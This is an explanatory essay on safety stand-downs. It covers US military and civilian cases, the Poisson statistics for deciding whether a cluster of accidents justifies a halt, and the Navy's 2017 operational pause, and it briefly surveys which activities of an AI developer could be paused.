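# Safety stand-downs: halting a whole organization after a cluster of incidents

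## What a safety stand-down is

A safety stand-down is a temporary halt of normal work that the head of an institution orders across all or most of it, usually after several accidents close together, so that its people can examine how they work before resuming. Most of the well-known cases come from the US military, and a small but typical one took place in March 2006. On Friday 3 March, a Navy jet crashed in north-eastern Oregon, the third aircraft the Navy had lost since late January. The same day, the Navy announced that it would ground its whole fleet of 3,800 aircraft for half a day. According to Fox News' *Navy to ground aircraft for safety review*, the order covered aircraft on 12 carriers around the world, and each squadron could choose its day as long as it finished by the end of the following week.

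Five parts describe this halt, and they describe any other stand-down as well:

1. The trigger is whatever leads the head of the institution to act. Normally it is a cluster, meaning several incidents closer together than the usual rate would lead one to expect. The Navy had counted nine major crashes since 1 October, which destroyed nine aircraft and killed ten naval aviators.
2. The order is the instruction itself, together with the authority of the person who gives it. Here that was Vice Admiral Jim Zortman, the commander of naval air forces.
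3. The scope settles who stops, for how long, and who is exempt. At Naval Air Station Fallon in Nevada about 40 aircraft stayed down for some four hours, but the base's rescue helicopters could still take off in an emergency, as the Nevada Appeal's *All US Navy aircraft grounded for safety exercise* reported.
4. The work done during the halt is what people do with the time. Aircrews went through their safety procedures and their "operational risk management", the military's routine for listing the hazards of a task beforehand and deciding what to do about each.
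5. The restart condition is what someone must show, and to whom, before work resumes. In 2006 it came to little more than finishing the review.

Zortman had no particular fault in mind. He told his squadrons that no single factor explained the crashes, and this is the usual reason for stopping everybody: a commander who knew the cause would fix the cause. Whether the crashes were a cluster at all is less clear. By the same date a year earlier the Navy had already had eight, so the count for the year was hardly unusual, and Zortman pointed to the previous two months instead. (The nine were Class A or "alpha" mishaps. A mishap is the US military's word for an accident, and Class A is its gravest grade. In 2006 that meant a death, a permanent disability, a lost aircraft or more than $1 million in damage. By 2022 the money threshold was $2.5 million, according to The War Zone's *Navy Marine aviation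 takes safety pause today after recent crashes*, so counts from different decades do not compare directly.)

### Measures that resemble it

Grounding a single aircraft type comes closest to a safety stand-down. In February 1996 the Navy grounded its 330 F-14 fighters for three days after three F-14s from Miramar, a naval air station in San Diego, crashed and killed four fliers and three civilians. It also began requiring F-14 pilots to stay below about half the aircraft's top speed when flying under 10,000 feet, and to use the afterburners, which give extra thrust, more sparingly. As the F-14 grounding ended, the Pacific Fleet ordered a two-day halt for all 1,600 of its aircraft, of every type, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pacific Fleet Begins Safety Stand-Down*. The Navy called both halts stand-downs, but strictly only the fleet-wide one qualifies, because in the F-14 halt the aircraft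 itself was under suspicion and the remedy was to limit how pilots flew it.

An organization's leaders order a stand-down, and it applies mostly to people who see nothing wrong with the job they are doing. When a worker refuses an unsafe job, the worker makes the decision. A roofer who refuses to go up because an anchor is loose stops one task at once, and work resumes when somebody fixes the anchor.

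A moratorium bans one kind of activity until some condition is met, while other work continues. In July 1974, a group of American biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues worldwide to postpone certain experiments that join DNA from different organisms until an international meeting could assess the hazards. The meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, California, and laboratories carried on with their other research in the meantime. This limited scope allows a moratorium to last for months or years, far longer than an institution can stop most of its normal work.

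The head of an organization who orders a safety stand-down also decides when it ends, which makes a stand-down quick to start but easy to end too soon. When a regulator suspends an operation, the institution no longer controls when it restarts. For example, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania to shut down in March 1987 after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty, and the owner could not decide on its own to restart it.

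The awareness day causes the most confusion because it is also called a safety stand-down. Navy guidance tells every command to hold at least one a year, usually lasting a day, in which a ship's crew stop all normal work except emergency repairs, correct safety defects and train. The same guidance recommends a stand-down when warning signs appear: rising injuries, a severe mishap or a near miss, or operations so heavy that training has slipped. The term therefore covers both scheduled events and responses to warning signs. Scheduled stand-downs are common. *Safety Stand Down 2026* (Donahue, 2026) records a summer stand-down at the Navy's base at Souda Bay in Greece, held on 12 May to "highlight safety" and the departments that sailors can turn to for guidance. *The Safety Stand Down* (Mazella and Meador) describes how such days look to the average sailor, who sits in an auditorium through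 the same seasonal talks on grilling, traffic and frying a turkey, and comes out muttering about a "waste of time". A stand-down ordered after deaths has the same name, so some sailors will presumably expect the same talks.

Outside the military, safety stand-downs are now usually scheduled by calendar. The US Department of Labor (2026) invited construction firms to the 13th annual National Safety Stand-Down to Prevent Falls, on 4–8 May 2026. Participating employers pause work to talk with their workers about falls, and may also inspect equipment or demonstrate harnesses and other protection, according to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC, 2026). Falls are the leading cause of death in construction every year, so the event addresses an ongoing danger and does not depend on a recent cluster of incidents.

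### Two cases at the edge

In January 2007 Vice Admiral Chuck Munns, the commander of the US submarine force, ordered all submarines to stand down after two accidents. In one, the sea swept four sailors off the USS Minneapolis-St. Paul as it left port, and two died. The trigger and the order fit the definition of a stand-down, but the submarines kept sailing. *After 2 accidents Navy orders all its subs to stand down* (Stars and Stripes, 2007) quotes a Navy spokesman explaining that deployed boats "just can't stop midway and sit in the ocean". Commanders had about a week to review recent and planned operations while normal operations continued, according to MarineLink. *2 accidents prompt sub force safety assessment* (Kakesako, 2007) reports that another spokesman, at Pearl Harbor, said the review should not affect normal operations.

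Calling this safety review a stand-down stretches the word, because routine operations continued, even though Munns himself had traced the accidents to "errors conducting normal routine operations". A halt frees hours for the review. Without one, commanders do the reviewing on top of a full week's work. A stand-down can still exempt units that cannot stop. When naval aviation paused for a day in June 2022, deployed units could hold their own stand-down when their schedules permitted, but everyone else stopped flying.

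The opposite case is a halt without a review. On 11 January 2023 the US Federal Aviation Administration held all domestic departures on the ground because the computer system that sends safety notices to pilots had failed. The order came from the top, and flights resumed once engineers had restored the system. A halt like this removes exposure to danger only while it lasts. That is enough when the problem is a broken computer, but a danger that comes from the way people work will return when work resumes unless they have changed something in the meantime. This is why the definition includes a review as well as a halt.

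### From the Navy to laboratories and building sites

The Navy's order of 14 November 1989 went further than any of these. That day an electrical fire aboard the helicopter carrier Inchon injured 31 people. Hours later, Navy Secretary H. Lawrence Garrett III and the chief of naval operations, Admiral Carlisle Trost, told ships, aircraft and shore units to suspend their normal schedules for two days, starting within the next three. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Suspends Operations to Review Safety*, the order followed at least ten significant accidents since October. A training jet had crashed on the deck of the carrier Lexington and killed five people, a fighter had dropped a 500-pound bomb on the cruiser Reeves, and a reserve attack jet had hit an apartment complex in Atlanta.

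The accident figures behind the order were ambiguous. Accidents had killed 102 people in the Navy so far in 1989, compared with 63 in all of 1988, but 47 of the 102 died in one explosion aboard the battleship Iowa in April. There had been 67 major accidents. A Navy spokesman noted that this was still below the record low of 69 in 1988, but six weeks of the year remained, and at the same pace 1989 would have ended with about 77.

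Trost saw "no common thread" in the accidents and asked whether people were getting careless. He told a Senate committee that sailors might have relaxed after demanding exercises at sea, as the Los Angeles Times' *Admiral Links Accidents to Letdown* reported. Eugene Carroll, a retired rear admiral, argued instead that the fleet had grown faster than its budgets for manpower and training, and that crews were working too hard for too long. If Carroll was right, two days of safety talks would not address the cause. A month later Trost told his skippers that supervisors had overestimated what their subordinates knew, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Admiral Scores Officers for Lapses in Navy Accidents*. That diagnosis fits Carroll's complaint about training at least as well as it fits carelessness.

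During the halt, sailors held safety meetings in missile rooms and ran firefighting drills on flight decks. At Miramar, which normally had 350 takeoffs a day, pilots and maintenance crews were to watch safety tapes and review their operations. Real-world operations, such as ship movements in the Persian Gulf and drug patrols, continued, and their commanders chose when to schedule the 48 hours. "This is a stand-down, not a shut down," a Navy spokesman told the Associated Press, in a report the University Daily Kansan ran as *Navy orders review of safety operations* (1989). Commanders had to report what they found, but the halt had a fixed length. The Los Angeles Times' *Navy Ends Two-Day Safety ‘Stand Down’* reported that ships, aircraft and shore bases began returning to normal duties after two days.

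The 1989 stand-down was probably the first across the whole Navy. A Pentagon spokesman said so at the time, and when the Navy stopped its ships in September 2000, Navy Commander Cate Mueller told CBS News that the last fleet-wide stand-down had been in 1989. The claim rests on the Navy's own account of its history, but no earlier case has surfaced. The method was already in use on a smaller scale at Miramar, which held eight-hour safety reviews four times a year.

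Later naval orders were narrower, covering either ships or aircraft but not both. The 2000 stand-down applied to ships (Honolulu Star-Bulletin, 2000). The U.S. Navy announced an aviation stand-down in October 2020, and AVweb's *Navy Holds Safety Pause Monday* describes another in June 2022.

| Date | Trigger | Who stopped | Length | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 1989 | At least ten accidents since October | Ships, aircraft and shore units | 48 hours within three days | Los Angeles Times |
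| September 2000 | Six collisions or groundings in a year | All 300 ships, where current operations allowed | One day | Honolulu Star-Bulletin; CBS News |
| March 2006 | Nine major crashes since October | All 3,800 naval aircraft | Half a day | Fox News |
| October 2020 | Two crashes in four days, two dead | Non-deployed aviation units | One day | U.S. Navy |
| June 2022 | Three crashes in a week, six dead | Non-deployed aircraft | One day | AVweb |

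The Navy has also used other names for a stand-down. It called for an "operational pause" in 2017, after a series of ship accidents in the Pacific, and a "safety pause" in 2022.

The term had spread beyond the armed forces by the mid-2000s. Laboratories used it for a halt to work, while industry mostly used it for awareness events. Los Alamos, the US nuclear-weapons laboratory, stood down in July 2004 after a laser injured a student's eye and classified disks appeared to be missing. Federal laboratories stood down in 2014 after finding dangerous germs in the wrong places. In *Bombardier Safety Standdown 2006*, Thurber (2006) explained to business aviation readers that the phrase "traditionally" meant a temporary halt to military operations after a string of accidents, but by then the aircraft maker Bombardier was using it as the name of an event. The construction industry's yearly event also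 began in 2014, counting back from the 13th in 2026. US fire departments have a stand-down week, which is long enough for every shift to take part, and its 2026 theme is fitness, according to FireRescue1's *Firefighter Safety Stand Down*.

### What an AI developer could halt

The normal work of a frontier AI developer, a company that trains the most capable AI models, consists largely of computing jobs, or workloads, and of the staff who run them. A model begins in pretraining, where it learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection. One pretraining run can occupy thousands of chips for weeks or months. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model then attempts tasks, and the training process adjusts it according to its scores. A task together with its tools and scoring rule is called an RL environment. Evaluations test what a model can do and how it behaves, and in some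 of them it tries to break into a simulated computer network. Staff also use models internally, often before release, and much of that use involves agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by operating software. Customers use the models through chat products and through interfaces that other companies build on. Running a trained model for any of these purposes is called inference. The head of a developer could halt any one of these activities and leave the others going, but the disruption and the danger differ greatly between them. A pretraining run can resume from its last saved state, so pausing it mainly loses time and leaves chips idle, whereas cutting off customers stops other people's work at once. A model in pretraining only predicts text, while an agent in an RL environment, in an evaluation or on an employee's machine takes actions, sometimes on systems connected to the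 outside world.

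## When a run of incidents justifies a halt

A cluster is an awkward trigger, because accidents bunch together even when the risk stays the same. At a steady average of one a month, some months pass without an accident and others have three. Statisticians describe this with the Poisson distribution, which gives the probability of each possible number of events in a period. It assumes that the average rate is constant and that one event makes another neither more nor less likely. If the average is $\lambda$ events per period, the probability of exactly $k$ events is

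$$P(k) = \frac{\lambda^k e^{-\lambda}}{k!}$$

where $e$ is about 2.718 and $k!$ is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to $k$ (with $0!$ equal to 1).

### What chance alone produces

Suppose an organization averages one serious accident a month, so that $\lambda = 1$. The Poisson formula gives a 36.8% chance of a month with no accident, 36.8% for one, 18.4% for two and 6.1% for three. These add up to 98.1%, which leaves 1.9% for four or more. The chance that at least one month in a year reaches four is $1 - 0.981^{12}$, or about 21%, so roughly one year in five contains such a month even when the work has not become more dangerous. A month with four accidents is therefore weaker evidence of increased danger than the 1.9% figure suggests.

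Commanders usually look back from the latest crash over whatever period makes the run stand out, as Zortman did in 2006 with the previous two months, rather than counting by calendar month. If any 30 consecutive days count, the chance of finding four accidents in some such period during the year rises to a little over 40%.

The opposite error is to miss a real rise. Suppose the true rate doubles to two a month. The chance of four or more in a given month is then 14.3%, and an organization that halts only at four in a month has a 37% chance of halting within three months of the doubling. Moving the threshold reduces one error and increases the other:

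| Halt when a month has at least | Chance of a false alarm in a year, at a steady one a month | Chance of a halt within three months, if the rate doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 3 accidents | 63% | 69% |
| 4 accidents | 21% | 37% |
| 5 accidents | 4% | 15% |

Counting over a longer period gives slightly fewer false alarms and slightly better detection than halting at four accidents in a month. An organization that halts at seven in a calendar quarter has a false alarm in about 13% of years and catches a doubling of the accident rate in the first full quarter 39% of the time. But at the doubled rate a quarter averages only six accidents, so the seventh, if it comes at all, usually comes late in the quarter.

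The US Navy has close to one Class A aviation mishap a month. It had 16 in fiscal year 2026, the most since the 17 of fiscal 2014, according to AVweb's *Navy Class A Aviation Mishaps Reach Decade High* (2026). Task & Purpose's *Navy and Marine aviation accidents doubled amid Red Sea fight* gives 14 for fiscal 2025 and eight for 2024. That makes 38 in 36 months. Even if the true rate had stayed the same throughout, chance would produce three yearly counts at least this uneven about one time in four. Chance can also produce a fall. Class A aviation mishaps across all the US services dropped from 54 in 2024 to 39 in 2025, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Aviation Mishap Task Force to Examine ‘Concerning’ Rise in Incidents*, and a gap that wide between two equally risky years would come up about one time in seven.

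It is also weak to assume a constant accident rate for an armed force, which flies more in some years than in others. Four of the Navy's 14 mishaps in fiscal 2025 appeared to involve combat in the Red Sea. Bradley Martin, a retired Navy captain at the RAND Corporation, told Task & Purpose that a ship working at that pace has more accidents partly because it has more chances to have them and partly because long deployments wear things down. Dividing accidents by flight hours adjusts for the extra chances but not for the wear, which is a real increase in risk. WVTF's *Navy hits 10-year high for accidents on ships and in the air* (2026) reports that the Navy's safety command listed no root cause for the 2026 totals, though the chief of naval operations, Admiral Daryl Caudle, has warned that the pace of deployment is affecting sailors and equipment.

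### The clusters behind recent orders

Most of the military's stand-down orders since 2020 have followed smaller clusters than any in the table. On 20 October 2020, an F/A-18E fighter crashed near China Lake, California, and its pilot ejected safely. Three days later, a T-6B training aircraft crashed in Alabama, killing both people aboard. Vice Admiral Kenneth Whitesell, the commander of naval air forces, then directed all non-deployed Navy aviation units to stand down on 26 October, USNI News (2020) reported. If serious accidents average one a month, the chance that another will follow any given accident within three days is roughly one in ten, and about seven years in ten will include at least one such pair.

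The pair stood out because of the year before. Fiscal 2020, which had ended on 30 September, was the first year without an aviation death since the Navy began tracking them in 1922, according to Military Times (2020). Such a year probably reflects good luck as well as good practice, so a more ordinary year after it will look like a decline in safety (statisticians call this regression to the mean).

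In March 2023, two US Army Black Hawk helicopters collided near Fort Campbell, Kentucky, killing nine soldiers. On 27 April, two Apaches collided in Alaska and killed three more. The next day General James McConville, the Army's chief of staff, grounded most of the Army's aviators until they had completed extra training, with an exemption for critical missions. Army officials said there did not appear to be a link between the two collisions, The Washington Times (2023) reported. Active units had from 1 to 5 May to finish the training, and the National Guard and Reserve had until 31 May, according to DW's *US Army grounds helicopters after recent fatal crashes* (2023). U.S. Army's *Fort Novosel conducts safety stand-down* (2023) counts 14 aircrew deaths because it includes an earlier accident in Alabama. It adds that Army aviation had the lowest incident rate in its history in the three years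 before fiscal 2023.

The number of deaths is a poor guide to whether risk has risen. Twelve of those 14 people died in two events, and the Poisson model applies to events. A collision that kills nine people is no stronger evidence of how often helicopters collide than one that kills two. The Iowa explosion distorted the Navy's death toll for 1989 in the same way.

In June 2022 the Navy and the Marine Corps both halted, on different evidence. The Navy acted after three crashes in California within a week, the first on 3 June, when an F/A-18E went down in the Mojave Desert (Aviation Week, *U.S. Navy, Marine Corps Hold Safety Stand Down Following Crashes*). It announced a pause on 13 June to review risk management and train crews in handling threats and errors (U.S. Navy, *Navy aviation units hold safety pause*, 2022). The Marine Corps counted from January, and cited six Class A mishaps, nine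 deaths and four destroyed aircraft in under six months. It ordered units to stand down for a day between 21 June and 1 July (U.S. Marine Corps, *Marine Aviation Safety Stand Down*, 2022). Six mishaps in nearly six months are somewhat better evidence than three in a week, because a longer period leaves less room for choosing a bad stretch. If the Marines' normal rate is about six a year, as their recent totals suggest, chance would produce a count that high between 5% and 6% of the time.

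The Marines' next halt had a weaker basis. On 18 September 2023 the acting commandant, General Eric Smith, ordered a two-day stand-down for all Marine aviation units after three Class A mishaps in six weeks, according to the U.S. Marine Corps' *Marine Corps orders aviation safety stand down* (2023). An F/A-18D had crashed in southern California on 24 August, killing its pilot, and an Osprey, a transport that takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane, had crashed off Australia on 27 August, killing three Marines. Police in South Carolina were still helping to search for the third aircraft, an F-35B fighter, when Inside Defense reported the order. A service with six serious accidents a year should expect three of them to fall within six weeks by chance in about four years out of ten.

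### Grounds other than the count

A commander can infer almost nothing about the accident rate from a single accident, but one accident can reveal a hazard that is present elsewhere. On 12 May 2026 a T-38 training jet crashed in Alabama after both pilots had ejected. A week later, with the cause still unknown, the Air Force grounded all its T-38s out of an "abundance of caution". Military Times' *T-38 Talon flight operations halted fleetwide amid crash investigation* (2026) reports that each aircraft could fly again after an inspection and any repairs. In August 2026 the Army halted all Apache training flights after a crash in Texas killed both soldiers aboard. According to Boston 25 News' *Army temporarily halts Apache helicopter training missions after Texas crash* (2026), the Army said the halt would last until it better understood the root cause.

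Neither halt needed statistics to justify it. If a part has failed in one T-38, the same part may be about to fail in another, so the expected harm of continuing to fly is large even if crashes have been rare. This reasoning supports stopping only the aircraft that might share the fault, which is why the Air Force and Army orders covered one type each. (The Army called its order a stand-down, though it was strictly a grounding.) The suspected fault can also turn out to be irrelevant. The Army had confirmed a transmission problem in its Apaches three months before the Texas crash, but an official said it played no part (Novelly, 2026, *Army’s Apache grounding prompted by deadly Texas crash will end this week*).

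Several similar accidents give a stronger reason to look for a shared cause than unrelated ones do. *Separate engine fires in 3 Navy, Marine Corps aircraft force emergency landings* (Seck, 2026) describes three in-flight engine fires in two months in the summer of 2026. Three similar fires are more informative than three unrelated accidents because investigators can compare parts, fuel and maintenance records. A shared cause may also affect more than one aircraft type. *Department of Defense Aviation Safety Mishap Review and Oversight Process* (Leavitt, 2018) describes maintainers in different squadrons, working on different aircraft, who put in the wrong engine oil, which led to several Class A mishaps. Halting only the first aircraft type to fail would have left the others flying with the wrong oil.

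Commanders do not always match the scope of a halt to the suspected cause. In August 2016, after three crashes of F/A-18s, two of them fatal, the head of Marine aviation ordered all his non-deployed squadrons, whatever they flew, to stop for 24 hours within seven business days. A spokeswoman told Marine Corps Times (2016) that this was different from grounding aircraft. The Army National Guard made a similar choice in February 2024, when it grounded its pilots to review safety policies and procedures after two Apaches crashed in two weeks (Winkie, 2024, *National Guard orders aviation safety pause after Apache crashes*). Halts this wide make sense if the commander suspects a problem in training or supervision that all squadrons share, but if the aircraft is at fault, they stop many people who have nothing to fix.

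### A slow rise in minor accidents

The Navy's order of May 2018 had a much better statistical basis than any of these, and no single dramatic accident prompted it. Vice Admiral Chip Miller, then commander of naval air forces, told every non-deployed squadron to stand down for 24 hours on a day of its choice before Memorial Day, at the end of the month. He cited the rate of Class C mishaps, which had risen from 9.86 per 100,000 flight hours in fiscal 2012 to 20.25 in fiscal 2017, as Inside Defense reported. In 2018 a Class C mishap meant damage of between $50,000 and $500,000, or an injury that kept someone off work for at least a day.

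Chance cannot plausibly explain that rise. According to Leavitt, who ran the Naval Safety Center at the time, the Navy flew about 942,000 hours a year up to 2012 and about 90,000 fewer a year afterwards. At those hours, the two rates work out to roughly 93 Class C mishaps in 2012 and 173 in 2017. A Poisson count typically varies from its average by about the square root of that average, or about ten here, and 173 is about eight times that far above 93.

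Minor accidents happen often enough to show a change in the accident rate quickly. An organization that averages eight a month and halts when a month reaches 15 has a 1.7% monthly chance of a false alarm, about the same as one that halts at four serious accidents in a month. If the accident rate doubles, the organization that counts minor accidents halts within three months about 95% of the time, compared with 37% for the one that counts only serious ones.

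But minor accidents are useful as a warning only if they share causes with serious ones, and the Navy's figures give reason for doubt. Leavitt told Congress in June 2018 that the Navy's Class A rate had shown no statistically significant change in ten years, a period that includes the entire Class C rise, though the Marine Corps' Class A rate was increasing. The difference probably arose because, by his account, most Class C mishaps happened on the ground during maintenance, when aircraft struck objects or objects struck them, while most Class A mishaps happened in flight.

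The cause was also fairly clear. Several studies had pointed to inexperience among the mid-ranking sailors who do and supervise maintenance, and Miller wrote in his message that the average sailor of one such rank had a year and a half less experience than five to ten years earlier. A 24-hour halt cannot make up that difference, but it can prompt supervisors to watch new maintainers more closely. Miller also announced wider rules on crew rest, a lesson he drew from the Navy's ship collisions of 2017.

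### Acting on a cluster that may be chance

The probability that a cluster reflects a rise in risk depends partly on how likely a rise seemed beforehand. Suppose a commander starts with a 10% suspicion that the accident rate has doubled from one a month to two, and a 90% belief that it has not changed. Under the Poisson model, $n$ accidents in a month are $2^n/e$ times as probable at the doubled rate as at the old one. For two accidents the ratio is about 1.5, which raises the 10% to 14%. Three accidents raise it to 25% and four to 40%. So even after four accidents in a month, the rate has probably not changed, and the two or three that have prompted most of these orders are only weak evidence of a rise.

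Weak evidence can justify a precaution that disrupts little, and a one-day halt disrupts little by military standards. When the Marine Corps ordered a 24-hour pause in August 2017, after a transport crash that killed 16 and a fatal Osprey crash, it spread the pauses over ten days so that they would not affect operations, according to AVweb's *Marines Hold Safety Stand-Down*. Waiting for the facts takes months. Leavitt testified that the Navy's schedule in 2018 allowed 157 days for the average mishap report, including the investigation and reviews by senior officers. If the rate in the example really has doubled, there would be about five extra serious accidents in those 157 days. John Cox, a pilot and safety consultant, defended the Apache halt of 2026 on these grounds, telling the Associated Press that "you're guessing until you get some hard answers".

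How strongly this argument supports a halt depends on what the halt accomplishes. A 14% chance of five extra accidents amounts to 0.7 of an accident on average. If the review has a one-in-ten chance of finding and correcting the problem at once, it prevents about 0.07 of an accident on average. The stoppage itself prevents less than that, since it removes only one day's exposure. That may well be worth a day without flying when the accidents kill people, but it is not obviously so, and a review with no real chance of finding anything is worth close to nothing. Hazard reports are a quicker way to act on a specific fault. Leavitt describes how investigators send them out as soon as they find a danger, and how they have led to inspections and groundings long before the full report appeared.

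The main drawback of frequent halts is probably alarm fatigue, in which people stop taking warnings seriously because most prove unfounded. A Marine aviator who served from 2016 to 2023 went through at least four service-wide aviation halts, in 2016, 2017, 2022 and 2023, and some of them followed clusters no larger than chance regularly produces. Scheduled events with the same name may add to the fatigue. *Army Aviation Safety Stand-Down Brings Leaders Together* (DVIDS, 2025) describes the "Aviation Safety Stand-Down" that North Carolina's Army aviators attended in December 2025 as an annual conference.

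The other common objection is that halts reduce flying practice, but this is a weak argument against a one-day halt. Critics of the 2017 pause, among them Representative Mac Thornberry, blamed the accidents on tight budgets and reduced flying time. If they were right, another day without flying would not fix the cause, but it would barely worsen it. The objection is stronger against long halts. In The Independent's *Data shows a spike in military aircraft accidents in 2024* (2025), the Associated Press reported that the rate of Class A accidents across the military rose 55% between the 2020 and 2024 budget years, and an expert it consulted listed flying time lost during the COVID-19 pandemic among several causes. In *Time for an Aviation Safety Stand Down?* (2025), the naval blogger cdrsalamander rejects that explanation, arguing that the effect would have appeared sooner. During the T-38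 halt, the Air Force moved its aircrews to simulators, which reduces the loss of practice but does not eliminate it.

cdrsalamander also doubted that the Navy needed a service-wide halt in 2025. The Navy's safety command plots the yearly rate of Class A flight mishaps between an upper and a lower limit, within which it treats variation as ordinary, and the rate for fiscal 2025 lay just above the upper one. The post argues that a total so close to the line probably hides a few aircraft types with bad records among many with normal ones, and that the Navy should look at those types first. The Associated Press figures fit that suggestion for the military as a whole: the Apache's rate of Class A accidents in 2024 was about four and a half times its rate four years earlier. The Pentagon, for its part, chose a review without a halt. In January 2026 it set up a task force on aviation mishaps, prompted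 by the high total of 2024, although by then the 2025 figure had already come down.

A commander can reduce both kinds of error by deciding in advance which incidents to count, over what period, and how many should trigger a halt. The threshold can be low if the halt lasts a day and reviewers have something definite to look for, but it should be higher if the halt keeps crews from flying for weeks. An accident that points to a fault in other aircraft can justify a halt regardless of the threshold.

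## Who stops and for how long: the US Navy in 2017

In August 2017 the US Navy had units in every fleet stop operations for about a day each, after four accidents in the western Pacific in less than seven months. Two long reviews followed, so we can compare the problems they found with those such a short halt could have found.

### Four accidents in seven months

The first two accidents killed nobody. On 31 January the cruiser Antietam was anchoring in Tokyo Bay in a strong wind when it drifted towards a shoal and struck the bottom with both propellers. On 9 May the cruiser Lake Champlain was escorting an aircraft carrier in the Sea of Japan on a clear day when it turned in front of a South Korean fishing boat and the two collided. The cruiser's crew had been tracking the boat on and off for more than an hour.

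At 1:30 a.m. on 17 June the destroyer Fitzgerald was crossing a busy sea lane off Japan when the container ship ACX Crystal struck its side. Seven sailors died. The officer in charge on the bridge had not called the captain, although standing orders required it.

Before dawn on 21 August the destroyer John S. McCain was entering the Singapore Strait when its captain told the bridge crew to split the steering and speed control between two consoles. The crew moved the steering to the second console without realizing it and announced that it had failed, though nothing was broken. In the confusion they slowed only one propeller, and the ship swung across the path of a tanker, the Alnic MC. Ten sailors died in the collision.

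These accounts come from the U.S. Navy's *Comprehensive Review of Recent Surface Force Incidents* (2017), which also lists the Navy's major collisions, groundings and similar accidents from 2007 to 2016. There were eight, or 0.8 a year. At that rate, the Poisson formula gives less than a 1% chance of four or more in a single year, so the 2017 cluster of four was far stronger evidence of a real problem than the runs of two or three crashes that have set off most aviation stand-downs.

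The Antietam, the Fitzgerald and the McCain all belonged to a group of 11 cruisers and destroyers based at Yokosuka, Japan. Admiral John Richardson, the Navy's top officer, had already tried a narrower response after the Fitzgerald collision. He ordered a review of procedures and training in the Asia-Pacific region only, as John Kirby, a retired rear admiral, explained in CNN's *U.S. Navy Expected to Order One-Day Operational Pause Following Recent Crash* (2017). The McCain collision came 65 days after the Fitzgerald's. Richardson told reporters he was worried "that there is something out there that we are not getting at", according to Stars and Stripes.

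### The order of 21 August

Within hours of the McCain collision, Richardson ordered an "operational pause" in all fleets worldwide. He expected it to last "one to two days" and left the specifics to the fleet commanders, as Ferdinando reported in *Navy Operations Chief 'Devastated' Over McCain Collision* (2017). A defense official told CNN (2017) that it was a one-day safety stand-down, held at the discretion of individual commands (ships, squadrons or shore units). Commands would hold their halts over a couple of weeks, according to WTKR's *US Navy plans 1-day operational pause following warship collisions*.

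Admiral Scott Swift, who led the Pacific Fleet, set tighter terms, requiring every command to devote a full workday to the pause by 28 August, with everyone taking part. "There can be no bystanders," he wrote in a message quoted in U.S. Pacific Fleet's *Swift to Fleet* (2017). He told crews to work through difficult scenarios involving the rules of the road at sea, standing orders, flying procedures and responses to equipment failures. He argued that long stretches of continuous operations wear down basic skills and leave some commands with "a false sense of their overall readiness". Kirby added that commanders should inspect radars and engines and ask sailors about their working conditions.

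The pause at Yokosuka took place on 23 August. Captains, officers and watchstanders (the sailors on duty at a given time) attended sessions on bridge teamwork, communications, radar fundamentals, risk management and past accidents. Instructors from the Afloat Training Group, which trains and certifies crews, led the sessions, according to the U.S. Navy's *US 7th Fleet Operational Pause Provides In-Depth Training on Watch Standing Fundamentals* (2017).

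The order also applied to people whose jobs did not involve steering ships. *NECC Forces Hold Operational Pause* (Kessler, 2017) describes how naval construction units in Virginia discussed in small groups what kept them from doing their jobs well, while bomb-disposal units talked about leadership and risk. Staff in one administrative office used the time to look for workplace hazards.

Some ships probably did not stop their main work. Bryan Clark, a former Navy official at the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA), a defense think tank, expected top-priority missions such as missile defense against North Korea to continue, according to CSBA's *Navy orders pause in operations, safety review after USS John S. McCain*. Clark was making a forecast from outside the Navy, and Swift had addressed his order to every command in his fleet. But a ship on missile defense could have followed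 the order without leaving its station by holding its review between watches, much as submarines did in 2007.

### The two reviews

On the same day, Richardson also ordered the Comprehensive Review, an investigation separate from the pause. A team of 34 people under Admiral Philip Davidson, who led the Navy's other main fleet command, had 60 days to complete it. According to the U.S. Navy's *Navy Provides Details of Comprehensive Review* (2017), a memorandum of 24 August set out the task. In September the Navy's civilian head, Secretary Richard Spencer, ordered another investigation, the Strategic Readiness Review, according to the U.S. Navy's *Navy Releases Strategic Readiness Review* (2017). Ships kept sailing while both teams worked.

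Davidson's team looked for causes on the ships and in the headquarters directly above them, while Spencer's team, which had no serving admirals, looked for systemic causes (*New SecNav report criticizes Navy culture and top brass decisions*, Defense News, 2017). Spencer's team produced a 96-page report in 90 days that traced the decline in readiness back to the end of the Cold War (*Navy in 30-Year Decline; Overhaul Needed, SecNav Review Finds*, 2017). Clark told Breaking Defense that the shortage of data weakened the report's argument (*Reviewing the Navy's Strategic Readiness Review*, 2017). The Comprehensive Review contains more data, so most of what follows relies on it.

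Its main finding about training was that headquarters sent out ships whose certifications had lapsed. A Navy ship must pass a test in each of its mission areas every cycle, which was 24 months for ships based in Japan. Those ships had completed 93% of their certifications in 2014 but only 62% in 2016. For each lapse, the ship wrote a plan that was supposed to explain how it would manage the extra risk. Davidson's team found that these plans almost always gave lack of training time as the cause and a new training date as the remedy, and that headquarters accepted them.

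However, all four ships in the accidents had passed their navigation certification. The test relied on checklists and did not assess how well the bridge worked with the combat information center, where sailors track nearby vessels on radar. A valid certificate did not show that a crew was competent, so lapsed certificates were only part of the problem.

Training had lapsed because the ships were too busy. Cruisers and destroyers in the Seventh Fleet, the Navy's western Pacific fleet, spent an average of 116 days at sea in 2015 and 162 in 2016. Several headquarters requested ships, and nobody ranked the requests. Longer repair periods took more time away from training. Some ships were also short of sailors, by as much as 15–20% in certain specialties, and the Navy filled gaps by lending sailors from ships under repair. Three of the sailors on the McCain's bridge were on loan from the Antietam,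 and two of them had officially qualified on the day they reported aboard.

The workload caused fatigue. The Fitzgerald's crew had to be back aboard by 6 a.m. the day before its collision with a container ship and then worked a full schedule. The sailors on watch when the ships collided had started their watch at 10 p.m. Surveys across the Navy's ships showed that sailors slept 28% less than the Navy's standard work week assumes. Crews in Japan told the team that their captains could not refuse a mission.

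### What one day could have found

A crew can learn a lot about itself in a day but correct much less. The table sorts the main findings of Davidson's team by whether a ship's crew could plausibly have reached them during a one-day halt.

| Finding | Could a crew find it in a day? | Who could correct it |
|---|---|---|
| Watchstanders kept poor logs and swapped places without permission | Yes, by checking the records | The captain |
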